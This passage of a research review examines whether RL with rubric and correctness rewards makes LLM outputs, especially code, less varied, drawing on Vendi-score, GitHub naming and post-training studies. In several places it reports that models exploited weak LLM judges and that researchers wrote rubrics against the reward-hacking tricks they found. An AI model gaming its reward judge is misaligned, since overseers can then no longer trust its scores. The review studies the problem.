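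Higher format scores don't imply a uniform format here, because the criteria measure whether each answer follows its own prompt's instructions. If one user asks for a table and another for a single paragraph, a model that follows both instructions varies its format more than one that gives everyone bullet points. Similarly, a model that learns each codebase's conventions varies its coding style between codebases.

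Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations labelled for answer length. It identified 70% of the answers labelled too brief, but only 14% of those labelled too wordy. A rubric criterion against padding would have little effect if the judge seldom detected it.

### Do high-scoring answers cluster?

A loss of variety matters less if the best answers were always similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* using moral dilemmas, which they expected to have many good answers. They took the dilemmas from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios with over 23,000 human-written criteria for judging the reasoning in an answer. Some of its tasks pose practical dilemmas, and others require the model to reason within a named ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.

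Zhang and colleagues compared four methods that maximise reward with FlowRL, a method designed to preserve variety. FlowRL trains the policy towards this distribution:

target probability ∝ exp(b × reward)

The developer sets b, which controls how heavily the target is weighted towards high scores. With b at 10, an answer that scores 0.05 below another should appear about 61% as often, whereas pure reward maximisation, if carried out perfectly, would eliminate it. Under FlowRL's target, two answers with equal rewards are equally likely, even if the original model was much more likely to produce one of them.

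GPT-5 was too expensive to grade every rollout, so the team trained the small Qwen3-1.7B model to imitate GPT-5's marks. The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria met minus the weighted share of undesirable ones, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The table shows the average scores for single answers:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | Llama 3.1 8B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B, theories | Llama 3.1 8B, theories |
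|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, came first every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning doesn't need a method that preserves variety, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. FlowRL, which is designed to preserve variety, came between DAPO and ordinary GRPO in all four columns, so other details of the algorithms evidently affected the score more than this design goal did. An average score also favours methods that concentrate on the highest-scoring answers, whereas FlowRL deliberately gives some probability to answers that score slightly lower.

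Some of DAPO's high scores for ethical theories could also reflect the small judge's mistakes. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on only 69% of its marks for the ethical theories, compared with 87% for the practical dilemmas. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which measured agreement differently, models exploited judges that agreed with the panel 76% and 83% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues plotted 500 high-scoring answers for each question, placing answers with similar meanings close together. In the six cases they show, the solutions to mathematics problems form several separate groups, while the answers to moral dilemmas form a single group. The researchers suggest that this grouping is why maximising reward works so well on the dilemmas. Six selected cases can't establish a general rule, and plots of this type can distort distances. The plots also include only answers that models wrote, so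 they may miss other good ones.

The clearest sign that answers become alike comes from one dilemma, in which a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues give summaries of two answers from each of three models, trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six answers describe the situation, list the pros and cons of praising or criticising the dress, and recommend an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. Even FlowRL's two answers differ mostly in wording.

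The reward may have encouraged this template. MoReBench's criteria cover ethical considerations, the interests of the people involved and practical recommendations, and an answer that lists both sides and then proposes a compromise can satisfy most of them. But the paper doesn't include the untrained models' answers to this dilemma. Those models may already have reasoned in the same way, so the paper doesn't show that the reward made the trained models' answers alike.

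*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, which appears to be a later version of the study and is listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, is more cautious. It links the clustering to current rubrics and adds that the results do not mean that diversity is unimportant. Which answers score highly depends on the rubric as well as the question, so a rubric that gave credit for reasoning from a single firm principle might produce several clusters. Code may be more like the mathematics problems than the dilemmas, because quite different programs can pass the same tests. If so, maximising a reward would risk losing more good solutions in code than it did in the dilemmas.

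### Rewards for a particular tone

Some developers write rubrics to change how a model sounds. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI's original Kimi K2 judged its own answers to open-ended requests. The model wrote several answers, then compared them in pairs using three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics expressed the company's general values, prescriptive rubrics were meant to prevent reward hacking, and human-written rubrics covered particular kinds of instruction. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the core values include clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, while the prescriptive rules forbid self-justification and opening with praise.

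Those prescriptive rules forbid specific things. A ban on opening compliments removes one common habit but leaves the model free to begin in any other way. A preference for fluency and clarity is broader, and its effect depends on what the critic rates as fluent. Moonshot let the critic weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", so Kimi K2's existing preferences could influence which of its answers training reinforced. Moonshot also updated the critic using tasks with verifiable rewards, which should make it judge correctness more reliably but would not obviously lead it to favour a wider range of styles.

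Other parts of K2's training also affected the length and variety of its answers. A penalty for answers over a set token budget counteracted the kind of growth in length that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. Moonshot sampled answers more randomly early in training, so that the model would not settle too soon on a poor approach to tasks such as creative writing, then reduced the randomness to make answers more consistent. K2's training may have influenced the prose of coding agents built on later Kimi models, although Moonshot could have changed its rubrics since.

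Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used rubrics to remove a uniform style, the preachy and artificial tone that many readers associate with AI. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples, drawing on a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, to produce a model called Rubicon. The model's average score on seven tests, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but its score on one of the instruction-following tests fell by 1.9 points.

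One of Huang and colleagues' rubrics, called "Plain Narrative", rewards short sentences, concrete details, restrained emotion and a calm acceptance of life and death. It counts artificiality and clichés as serious faults. A judge scores each answer's voice, ideas and language separately from 1 to 5. The researchers report that the resulting prose sounds more human and less formulaic.

A model trained out of one recognisable style can still settle into another. If the rubric's reward made every story quiet, concrete and resigned, the stories would sound less like typical AI prose but would be just as similar to one another. A model with a wider range would write plainly when asked and in other ways when the request called for them. Using different rubrics for different tasks, as the Rubicon team did, should help. But the team measured the quality of the writing and not its variety, so the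 experiment shows that rubrics can steer style but doesn't show that they widen a model's range.

The printed example also suggests the steering was imperfect. Asked when it had felt most alive, Rubicon wrote a story titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", which opens with a whispering alpine wind. That is arguably more ornate than a rubric for plain narrative should reward.

Huang and colleagues also encountered reward hacking early on. They examined answers with suspiciously high scores, wrote another rubric describing the tricks they found, and used it in later training. One more recent attempt to fix the problem is in *MetaRubric* (2026), where the judge is instructed to require correct substance instead of giving credit for tone or headings.

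### Explanations of code

None of these experiments measured explanations of code. Mahmoud and colleagues studied medicine and science, Zhang and colleagues studied moral dilemmas, and Huang and colleagues write that they did not design their rubrics for mathematics or coding. Cursor's reward for good communication may affect how its agent explains code, but no published control run isolates that effect or the effects of its style rewards.

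*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a rubric for a report on common network failures, which suggests how developers might score technical explanations. Some criteria are specific to the subject, such as identifying several kinds of failure and describing their symptoms. Others, such as clear organisation and a professional, objective tone, would suit a report on almost any technical topic. The rubric also penalises irrelevant material and bare lists of failures, so it does not reward coverage alone.

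If developers applied general criteria like these to every explanation of code, the explanations could come to share the same headings and style even where the technical content differed. Suppose a user asks why the cancelling program chooses a new leader when the lead reaches zero. It is enough to answer that, at zero, the votes so far have cancelled out in pairs, so the count can start afresh. A rubric might have five equally weighted criteria: that reason, a summary of the function, its running time, a worked example and a warning about lists with no majority. The one-sentence answer would score 0.2, and an answer that covered all five would score 1.

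## How uniform is model-written code compared with human code?

To measure how much a model's programs vary, researchers need to quantify the differences between many correct programs for the same task, not just print single examples as Robeyns and Aitchison did. One recent study measured these differences in solutions to contest problems, and others have tracked naming habits in public code on GitHub. These studies describe how uniform the code is but can't show why.

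### Counting distinct solutions

The *Vendi score* measures how varied a sample of programs is, taking account of how similar they are. A simple count would treat two programs that differ in one variable name as two different programs. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted the score from a measure of biodiversity. It gives an *effective number* of distinct items, so a sample that scores 5 is as varied as five items with nothing in common.

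To compute it, a researcher first gives every pair of programs a similarity, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. These similarities form a square table. Dividing the table by the number of programs and taking its eigenvalues gives a set of numbers λ that add up to 1. Then:

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × log λ)

If the programs fall into groups that are identical inside and wholly different from one another, the eigenvalues are simply each group's share of the sample. With four programs, the score works out as follows:

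| Four programs | Eigenvalues above zero | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 |
| Three identical, one wholly different | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| All wholly different | 0.25 four times | 4 |
| Every pair 0.9 similar | 0.925, then 0.025 three times | 1.42 |

The last row shows that four programs can score above 1 even if they use the same method with small differences, so the score is not a count of algorithms. A larger sample of such programs scores higher (1.86 for 25 programs). The score also depends on what the similarity measures, so the same four programs could score high for naming and low for method.

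Rare methods barely affect the Vendi Score. If 24 of 25 programs count the votes and one cancels them in pairs, the score is 1.18, even though the sample contains two methods. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give rare items more weight, and one of them would give the same sample a score of 1.83.

### Contest solutions by people and by models

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, October 2026) used the standard Vendi score to compare the variety of human and model solutions to 1,000 programming-contest problems. Jangra and Muresan asked 24 models for 50 C++ programs per problem, without requesting variety, and kept only the programs that passed the tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score of the models, an average of 4.84 per problem. The human solutions averaged 14.27, although there were only 26.6 of them per problem, compared with 42.8 correct programs from Gemini.

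The paper's abstract gives the models' diversity as about 31% of the human level, but Gemini's score of 4.84 is 34% of the human score of 14.27. The 31% apparently comes from a comparison with equal sample sizes. Larger samples usually have higher Vendi scores, so Jangra and Muresan also drew the same number of programs from each side, repeated the draw 200 times and averaged the results. With about 25 programs from each, Gemini scored 4.18 and the humans 13.29, which gives 31%. Increasing the Gemini sample from about 25 programs to about 43 raised its score by only 0.66, so most of the extra programs were similar to ones already in the sample.

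The 31% belongs to the model with the highest overall score, and many weaker models come closer to the human figure:

| Model | Programs that passed | Programs compared per problem | Model's score | Human score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.9% | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.6% | 21.9 | 4.32 | 11.29 | 38% |
| Codestral 22B | 11.9% | 14.4 | 3.46 | 6.79 | 51% |
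| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.9% | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

The percentage depends heavily on the sample size and on which problems a model can solve, so it doesn't show that the tiny Qwen model can use nearly as many methods as people do. That model solved only 49 of the 1,000 problems more than once, and a sample of about eight programs can't score above eight, whether people or a model wrote them. The percentage is therefore a poor way to rank models, and comparing a model before and after training would require the same problems and the same number of programs each time.

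Jangra and Muresan also found that model-written code varied less than human code in a test that doesn't use the Vendi score. They had an LLM label each program's general approach, techniques and data structures. They then took problems with two human reference solutions that took different approaches, and checked whether a sample of ten programs included both. Samples from Gemma 4 31B, one of the stronger models, included both 28.2% of the time, compared with 70.0% for other human solutions. Where the two references differed only in their data structures, the figures were 10.0% for Gemma and 79.6% for humans.

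The models also tended to choose the methods that more people had chosen. Across problems, the correlation between a method's popularity among people and its popularity among a model's programs averaged 0.695, where 1 would be a perfect match. Together with the low Vendi scores, this suggests that models mostly repeat the common methods and leave out many of the others. The correlation alone isn't evidence of uniformity, because if 60% of people count and 40% cancel, a model that did the same would match them perfectly while being just as varied.

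Combining models restores only part of the variety seen in human code, which suggests that different models often favour the same methods. Pooling the programs of all 24 models raised the score from 4.32, the best single model's result with matched samples, to 6.69, still less than half the human score. A single model instructed to avoid its earlier solutions scored higher than the pool.

Judging by the pass rates, seven Google models wrote about 72% of all the correct programs, and none of the 24 models tested was a GPT or Claude model. If the researchers sampled evenly from all the correct programs, the result is mostly evidence that Google's models write similar code, and weaker evidence that models from different companies do.

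### Does the comparison exaggerate the gap?

The study compared programs by many human authors with repeated samples from each model. Fifty samples from Gemini are like fifty attempts by one programmer, who would also repeat favourite methods. Nobody has measured how much one person's fifty attempts would vary, so the study can't show that a model is more repetitive than a person. Its results are more relevant to the concern that thousands of programmers who once wrote their own solutions might now all ask the same model.

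The selection of problems and solutions may also make human code look more varied than it is. To build the benchmark, Jangra and Muresan looked for two human solutions with different algorithms to each problem, and they kept 7,623 of 9,193 problems. Problems with only one sensible method are therefore probably under-represented.

The paper also doesn't fully explain how the researchers chose the human solutions. The typical problem had 185 correct ones, but the comparison used only about 26. An earlier filter had picked programs largely because they were very different from each other, but it left only 19 for the typical problem, so the comparison set can't simply be the filter's output. If the researchers chose even some of those 26 for their differences, 14.27 overstates the variety of ordinary human solutions.

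The similarity measure is an *embedding model*, which turns each program into a list of numbers so that similar programs should get similar lists. Jangra and Muresan trained it to imitate the judgements of LLMs. On 700 test pairs, its ROC-AUC against the majority judgement of six LLMs was 0.727, where guessing would give 0.5.

Human judgments may not be a much firmer standard. In earlier research that the paper cites, agreement between human annotators fell from 0.58 to 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) as the programs' text became less similar.

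Random errors in the similarity measure matter less here than its tendency to count differences in wording as differences in method. The measure gave an average similarity of 0.87 on six hand-made pairs of Python programs that behave the same way but look different, and 0.65 on 17 pairs with different behaviour. So it detects differences in method, but different wording also lowers the similarity. Contest programmers have their own shortcuts and naming habits, and 26 authors will have more of these than one model. Some of the measured diversity in the human code may therefore come from wording rather than method.

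Most of these problems would make the gap look larger than it is, so the 31% figure probably underestimates how much human variety a model reproduces. They are less likely to explain the whole gap, because it is so large and extra samples from the models added so little. It is unclear how far the gap extends beyond contests. Contest problems often reward a clever algorithm, whereas much everyday programming consists of connecting existing parts, where structure and naming leave more room for choice than the algorithm does.

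### Naming habits on GitHub

Larger studies of real projects have looked mainly at surface style. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six LLMs to solve contest problems and to rewrite human solutions. The models generally used longer names than people did, and more *snake_case*, which joins words with underscores, as in `max_length`. The researchers then looked for the same habits in about a million files from 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% to 49.8%.

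This fits the idea that models are influencing how people write code, but the rise could have other causes. Python's official style guide has long recommended snake_case for functions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends began before LLMs were widely used. They didn't estimate how much of the code was written by models. In C and C++, few naming habits showed a clear trend.

A habit can also become more common without reducing variety. When 40.7% of Python function names used snake_case, two names picked at random would differ on this feature 48.3% of the time. At 49.8%, they would differ 50.0% of the time, so the names became very slightly more mixed. Variety would fall noticeably only if the share rose well past half.

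How closely model-written code resembles human code also depends on how people use the model. When the six models solved a problem from scratch in Python, their code's similarity to a human solution was 0.21 to 0.27. When they rewrote that solution, the similarity was 0.50 to 0.85. A programmer who asks a model to revise existing code will therefore get code closer to the original style than one who asks for a new program.

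Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, measured variety directly. They described each repository by 27 features of its function, parameter and variable names, such as average length, number of words and share in snake_case. They grouped repositories by language and the quarter they were created, then calculated the average distance between repositories in each group. For Python, which had about 225,000 repositories in the sample, that distance fell by 19.7% between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It also fell in the newest groups for the other five languages, but from different starting points. In TypeScript, for example, variety had grown for years before dropping sharply.

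Tamura and Tsugawa warn that this fall in variety doesn't show that repositories are moving towards one style, or towards the style of LLMs. Suppose average function-name length ranges from 5 to 25 characters across repositories in one year and from 10 to 20 a few years later. The spread has halved, but the midpoint is still 15. If models prefer 25-character names, the repositories with the longest names have moved away from the models' style. To show movement towards that style, a study would have to measure each group's distance from model-written code.

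Among repositories created in September 2025, the same researchers also compared those whose commit messages mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek with those whose messages did not. Names were longer in the first group in all six languages, and function names followed each language's usual convention more often. In Python, 80.2% used snake_case, against 73.2% in the other group. In Java, 85.6% used camelCase (as in `maxLength`), against 77.8%. The tools may therefore be strengthening each language's existing conventions, which would make code within a language more alike and keep the languages distinct.

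The labels are rough, because a project may mention Claude without using it to write code, and many people use such tools without saying so. The dates are also approximate. Tamura and Tsugawa analysed each repository as it was when they downloaded it, so code in the older groups may include later changes.

In long-lived projects, however, *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent rise in similarity between functions. The study compared functions within each of 50 Java and Python projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026, by which time all the projects showed signs of using coding agents. In Java, similarity was significantly lower in 2024 and 2026 than in 2021, while Python showed no significant change.

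The fall since 2021 may be partly due to the method. Marchezan and colleagues compared all the functions in a project for 2021, about 20,000 on average, but only newly added functions for the later years, about 2,000. A function is more likely to have a close match among 20,000 functions than among 2,000. The 2024 and 2026 sets are similar in size, and between those years the median similarity over all pairs rose, from 0.472 to 0.506 in Java and from 0.448 to 0.544 in Python on one of the two semantic measures. These medians give more weight to large projects, which the study's statistical tests avoid doing.

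Similarity within a project can't show whether different projects are becoming more alike. Even if every team's model followed the same general style, functions within one project could still differ because they do different jobs.

### What uniform code might cost

Uniform code may make programs more likely to fail on the same inputs. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program independently, a practice called *N-version programming*, so that one version can expose or compensate for another's errors. The survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes this as one of the earliest ways of using software diversity to tolerate faults. It works only if the versions tend to fail on different inputs.

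In Eckhardt and Lee's model, versions of a program written by separate teams tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. If two versions each fail on 1% of inputs and the failures are unrelated, both fail on 0.01% of inputs. If all the failures instead occur on a difficult 2% of inputs, where each version has a 50% chance of failing, each version still fails on 1% of inputs on average. But both now fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs and 50 times as many as before. Knight and Leveson found such shared failures in an experiment with 27 human-written versions.

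This problem could be worse among programs that share a method. If the cancelling program returns the wrong name for a list with no majority, a second copy will return the same name. The counting program might return a different one, which would show that something is wrong.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested how often programs fail together in practice. They used three contest problems, with human solutions from before LLMs were common and new solutions from 14 models in four programming languages. They paired programs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed the same test. The table gives the number of times less often a pair failed than a single program, at the same average failure rate for single programs in each row:

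| Problem | Single program fails | If failures were unrelated | Two human programs | Two LLM programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | not stated |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Every pairing in the table, including human pairs, did worse than it would have if failures were unrelated. LLM pairs did far better than human pairs on one problem and worse on the other two. Pairing a person's program with a model's worked best wherever the table has a figure for it, which suggests that people and models often make different mistakes. All these figures are rough. Almeida and colleagues discarded the least reliable programs to reach such low failure rates, so the results may depend on a few remaining faults.

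The LLM programs in this experiment came from many models, languages and sampling settings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a company gets both versions from one model with one prompt. Using different models doesn't always prevent shared failures, though. On the Factors and Factorials problem, both the commercial and the open models often failed nearly all of the 99 tests, possibly because they got the required output format wrong. Programs can be based on the same misreading of the requirements even if their algorithms differ, so counting the different algorithms can't replace checking for shared failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring both.

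The other suggested harm is to what programmers learn. Jangra and Muresan argue that people who mostly see model-written code will encounter fewer methods, which would narrow their "algorithmic vocabulary". Someone who asks a model for the election function will probably get the counting program, and may never learn that the votes can cancel in pairs. A contest archive with dozens of people's solutions would more likely show both methods. But most working programmers never browsed such archives, and anyone can ask a model for a second method. The study included no programmers, so this effect is still a prediction.

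## Does training cause the uniformity, and do quality rewards add to it?

Jangra and Muresan compared finished models with people, so their results don't show at which stage of training the models' programs became alike. Researchers investigate that by testing the same model before and after each stage. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Many add *preference tuning*, which trains the model on judgements about which answers are better. One common method is *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning on tests or other rewards usually comes last.

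A model could lose variety at any of these stages, or it could write uniform code from the start because the code it first learned from was uniform. A code-quality reward causes only the loss of variety that would not have happened in the same training without it.

### Programs that do different things

A model that makes many mistakes can look varied, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only programs that run. They removed the task from 108 programming-contest problems, leaving a description of the input. In one prompt, the model has to write a function that processes up to 30 sets of four real numbers, with no instruction about what the function should calculate.

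The researchers sampled 32 programs per prompt and ran each one on a fixed set of inputs. They called a program *valid* if it returned a result for every input without an error, and they treated two valid programs as *distinct* if any of their outputs differed. The basic measure is:

effective semantic diversity = number of distinct valid programs ÷ number of programs sampled

Suppose a supervised model writes 12 valid programs out of 32, and 10 of them are distinct. After preference tuning, it writes 28 valid programs out of 32, and 16 of them are distinct. Its effective semantic diversity rises from 0.31 to 0.50, but the distinct share of its valid programs falls from 83% to 57%.

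The real models changed in much the same way. Shypula and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and the Tulu models, which other developers trained from the same base models. The table gives effect sizes for preference-tuned models compared with supervised ones. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and the researchers count values above 0.8 or below -0.8 as large.

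| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are valid | +0.97 | not applicable |
| Variety in behaviour | +0.77 | −1.31 |
| Variety in syntax | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Variety in wording | −0.83 | −0.05 |
| Variety according to a code-embedding model | −1.86 | −1.39 |

Preference tuning produced more distinct working programs because more of the programs worked, but a larger share of the working programs duplicated one another's behaviour.

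The syntax and wording rows matter more for style. The syntax measure replaces all names with standard ones and compares small pieces of program structure, so it distinguishes a loop from a recursive function but ignores variable names. Variety in syntax fell sharply across all programs, but among valid ones the difference was small and not statistically significant. Much of the apparent loss of variety may therefore have come from writing fewer broken programs. However, the set of valid programs was smaller, which could have hidden a real loss.

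The behaviour measure does not detect different methods for the same task. The counting and cancelling programs return the same winner for every list with a majority, so on such lists they would count as duplicates. A program that returns the winner and one that returns the winning margin would count as distinct, even if both tally the votes in the same way. The result is therefore about which program a model chooses to write when the request leaves that open, whereas a style reward could reduce variety in how the model writes a program that the request specifies.

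The comparison also can't isolate reinforcement learning. Shypula and colleagues labelled each model by the most aggressive method in its training, so a model in the reinforcement-learning group may also have been trained with DPO. Compared with the DPO models, the reinforcement-learning group showed no significant difference in distinct behaviour, but its programs were less varied in syntax (−0.60) and wording (−0.78). The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have changed their training a great deal since.

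### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a newer model through each stage. They used Olmo 3 because its developers released both the training data and a copy of the model from every stage. They tested 13 versions, each with about seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included code, mathematics, summaries and stories, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The versions followed three routes from the same base model:

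- *Think* learned to imitate the reasoning of two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- *Instruct* went through the same three stages, with examples from more sources and without the written reasoning.
- *RL-Zero* went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The main measure was the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt, according to a language model that compares sentences. The table shows how much each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

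| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety on both routes that used it. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's larger loss to its examples, which came from two related teachers and so were more alike than examples from a wide range of sources. But Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and restored some of what was lost. Instruct's result therefore mixes the effect of broader examples with the effect of retraining a model that had already narrowed.

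DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Instruct's preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model, so this comparison is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of a judge's preferences. Karouzos and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that Think had little variety left for DPO to remove.

Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average, but a larger one on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety. In Think, it made answers slightly more varied in meaning on most tasks but more uniform in wording on nearly all tasks. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a model's writing more uniform, even though the reward has no criterion for style.

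RL-Zero's 93% overstates its useful variety. Those models solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, against 93% for Think, so some of their variety consisted of wrong answers. To separate errors from useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On two sets of short Python tasks, 38% of the loss of variety remained for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The rest of the loss on these tasks came from the models making fewer mistakes. On instruction following, 83% of the loss remained among the answers that met the instructions.

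The code figures may understate the loss of variety, because the measure was designed for English sentences and could miss a change of method. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the syntax of correct programs, on a scale from 0 (the same structure) to 1 (nothing in common). They report 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. These scores come from different benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the loss, but the researchers conclude that Think's correct programs had become structurally alike.

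The RL-Zero models also give some evidence on whether the kind of reward matters. Across all tasks, the model trained on code rewards kept 88% of the base model's variety, while the one trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99%. On code tasks alone, the code-trained model kept 90%, and a model trained on general rewards kept 100%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that more specific rewards narrow a model more. If so, a detailed style rubric might narrow a model more than a general one. But a handful of models is weak evidence for a rule, and a version trained on code rewards for longer was more varied than the base model on HumanEval.

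### Rewards for correctness alone

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) tested correctness rewards more directly in *Beyond Pass@k*. They trained two Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 7B on three sets of programming problems, with rewards based only on tests. They then sampled 200 programs per test problem and compared them using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that largely ignores names, layout and comments. They defined JPlag diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of programs.

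In 2,745 comparisons between a trained model and its starting point, one for each model and test problem, diversity fell in 57.2% and rose in 36.1%, with an average fall of 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Vendi score fell in 65.3%. Over the same training, the chance that a single attempt succeeded rose by 9.5 percentage points. A correctness reward can therefore make programs more alike without a quality reward, but in these runs the effect was modest and diversity often rose instead.

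These comparisons include failed programs, so part of the fall could again come from models making fewer errors. Le Bronnec and colleagues also measured correct programs separately, but they only compared training methods with one another, not with the starting models.

The comparison between methods is still useful because it shows that two rewards based on the same tests can leave different amounts of variety. Ordinary training reinforces every program that passes. A *Pass@k objective* rewards the whole group if at least one of its k programs passes, and in its basic form it credits a program only if the group would have failed without it. If only one program in ten passes, it gets the credit, but if two pass, neither does, because either one would have been enough. This removes much of the incentive to repeat a solution that already works.

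Among correct programs, models trained with Pass@k had higher JPlag diversity than those trained ordinarily in all nine combinations of model and problem set. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the score was 0.48 with Pass@k training and 0.28 with ordinary training. The researchers also repeated the training five times with Qwen3-4B on each of two problem sets. This comparison counted all programs, including incorrect ones, and the Pass@k models were again more varied on average.

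The gap may partly reflect how much the models learned. In eight of the nine combinations, the Pass@k model succeeded less often in a single attempt than the model given ordinary training. For Qwen3-8B on the TACO contest problems, the rates were 15.8% and 29.2%. The two methods also differed in more than how they assigned credit, since Pass@k training used groups of 10 programs and ordinary training used groups of 32.

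JPlag measures a program's structure, which does not always match its algorithm. In one example, though, it sorted programs into groups that a programmer would recognise. The task was to check whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. One group built up a set of reachable totals, another filled in a table of true and false values, and a third searched recursively. All the tasks were short, and Le Bronnec and colleagues caution that coding agents working on large projects may behave differently.

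In another experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained models on mathematics problems and database queries, rewarding only correct answers. With the usual reverse KL penalty, the model ended up with a single solution style, while with a forward KL penalty it kept several. However, they applied the forward penalty only to problems the model already solved reliably and left it free to explore on the rest, so the direction of the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

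### The missing experiment on quality rewards

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a coding model with and without a quality or rubric reward and then compared the variety of its programs. Robeyns and Aitchison measured quality but not variety, as did Mahmoud and colleagues. In the moral-reasoning study by Zhang and colleagues, every trained model learned from the same kind of reward. For Composer 2, Cursor reported only an indirect sign of variety, the model's best-of-K score.

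The closest evidence comes from short stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write fiction in two ways. In the first, a judge scored each story against a fixed rubric. In the second, the judge compared stories in pairs, and the researchers introduced one new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion received half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half.

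The policy's entropy fell to 73% of its starting value with the fixed rubric but stayed at 93% with the changing one. The model trained on the fixed rubric also repeated phrases more and put non-English words into a few stories. Motwani and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, so a fixed rubric can apparently narrow a model's output even when the training method does not divide by the standard deviation.

The two methods differ in how they judge outputs and when they introduce the criteria. In another run, the judge compared pairs but used all the criteria from the start, and entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps. This suggests that introducing the criteria gradually helped preserve variety.

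A fixed target might cause trouble because a model can keep optimizing for a criterion after doing so has stopped improving the work. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence, the models kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. If the same happens with code, a model could keep adding comments or splitting up functions long after its code had become clear enough.

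These experiments can't show how much of the drop in entropy the rubric caused. Motwani and colleagues had no comparison model trained for as long on a reward without a rubric, and reinforcement learning often lowers entropy whatever the reward. Entropy is also only an indirect measure of how varied the stories were.

### Separating the possible causes

Each study changes some of the possible causes and leaves others mixed together:

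| Study | What the comparison can show | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Jangra and Muresan | finished models write less varied code than many people do | every stage of training |
| Shypula and colleagues | later stages change the variety of working programs | the training method, its examples and its rewards |
| Karouzos and colleagues | how much variety Olmo 3 loses at each stage | the method and the data within a stage |
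| Le Bronnec and colleagues | correctness rewards can change the structure of programs | loss of errors and loss of useful variety, relative to the starting model |
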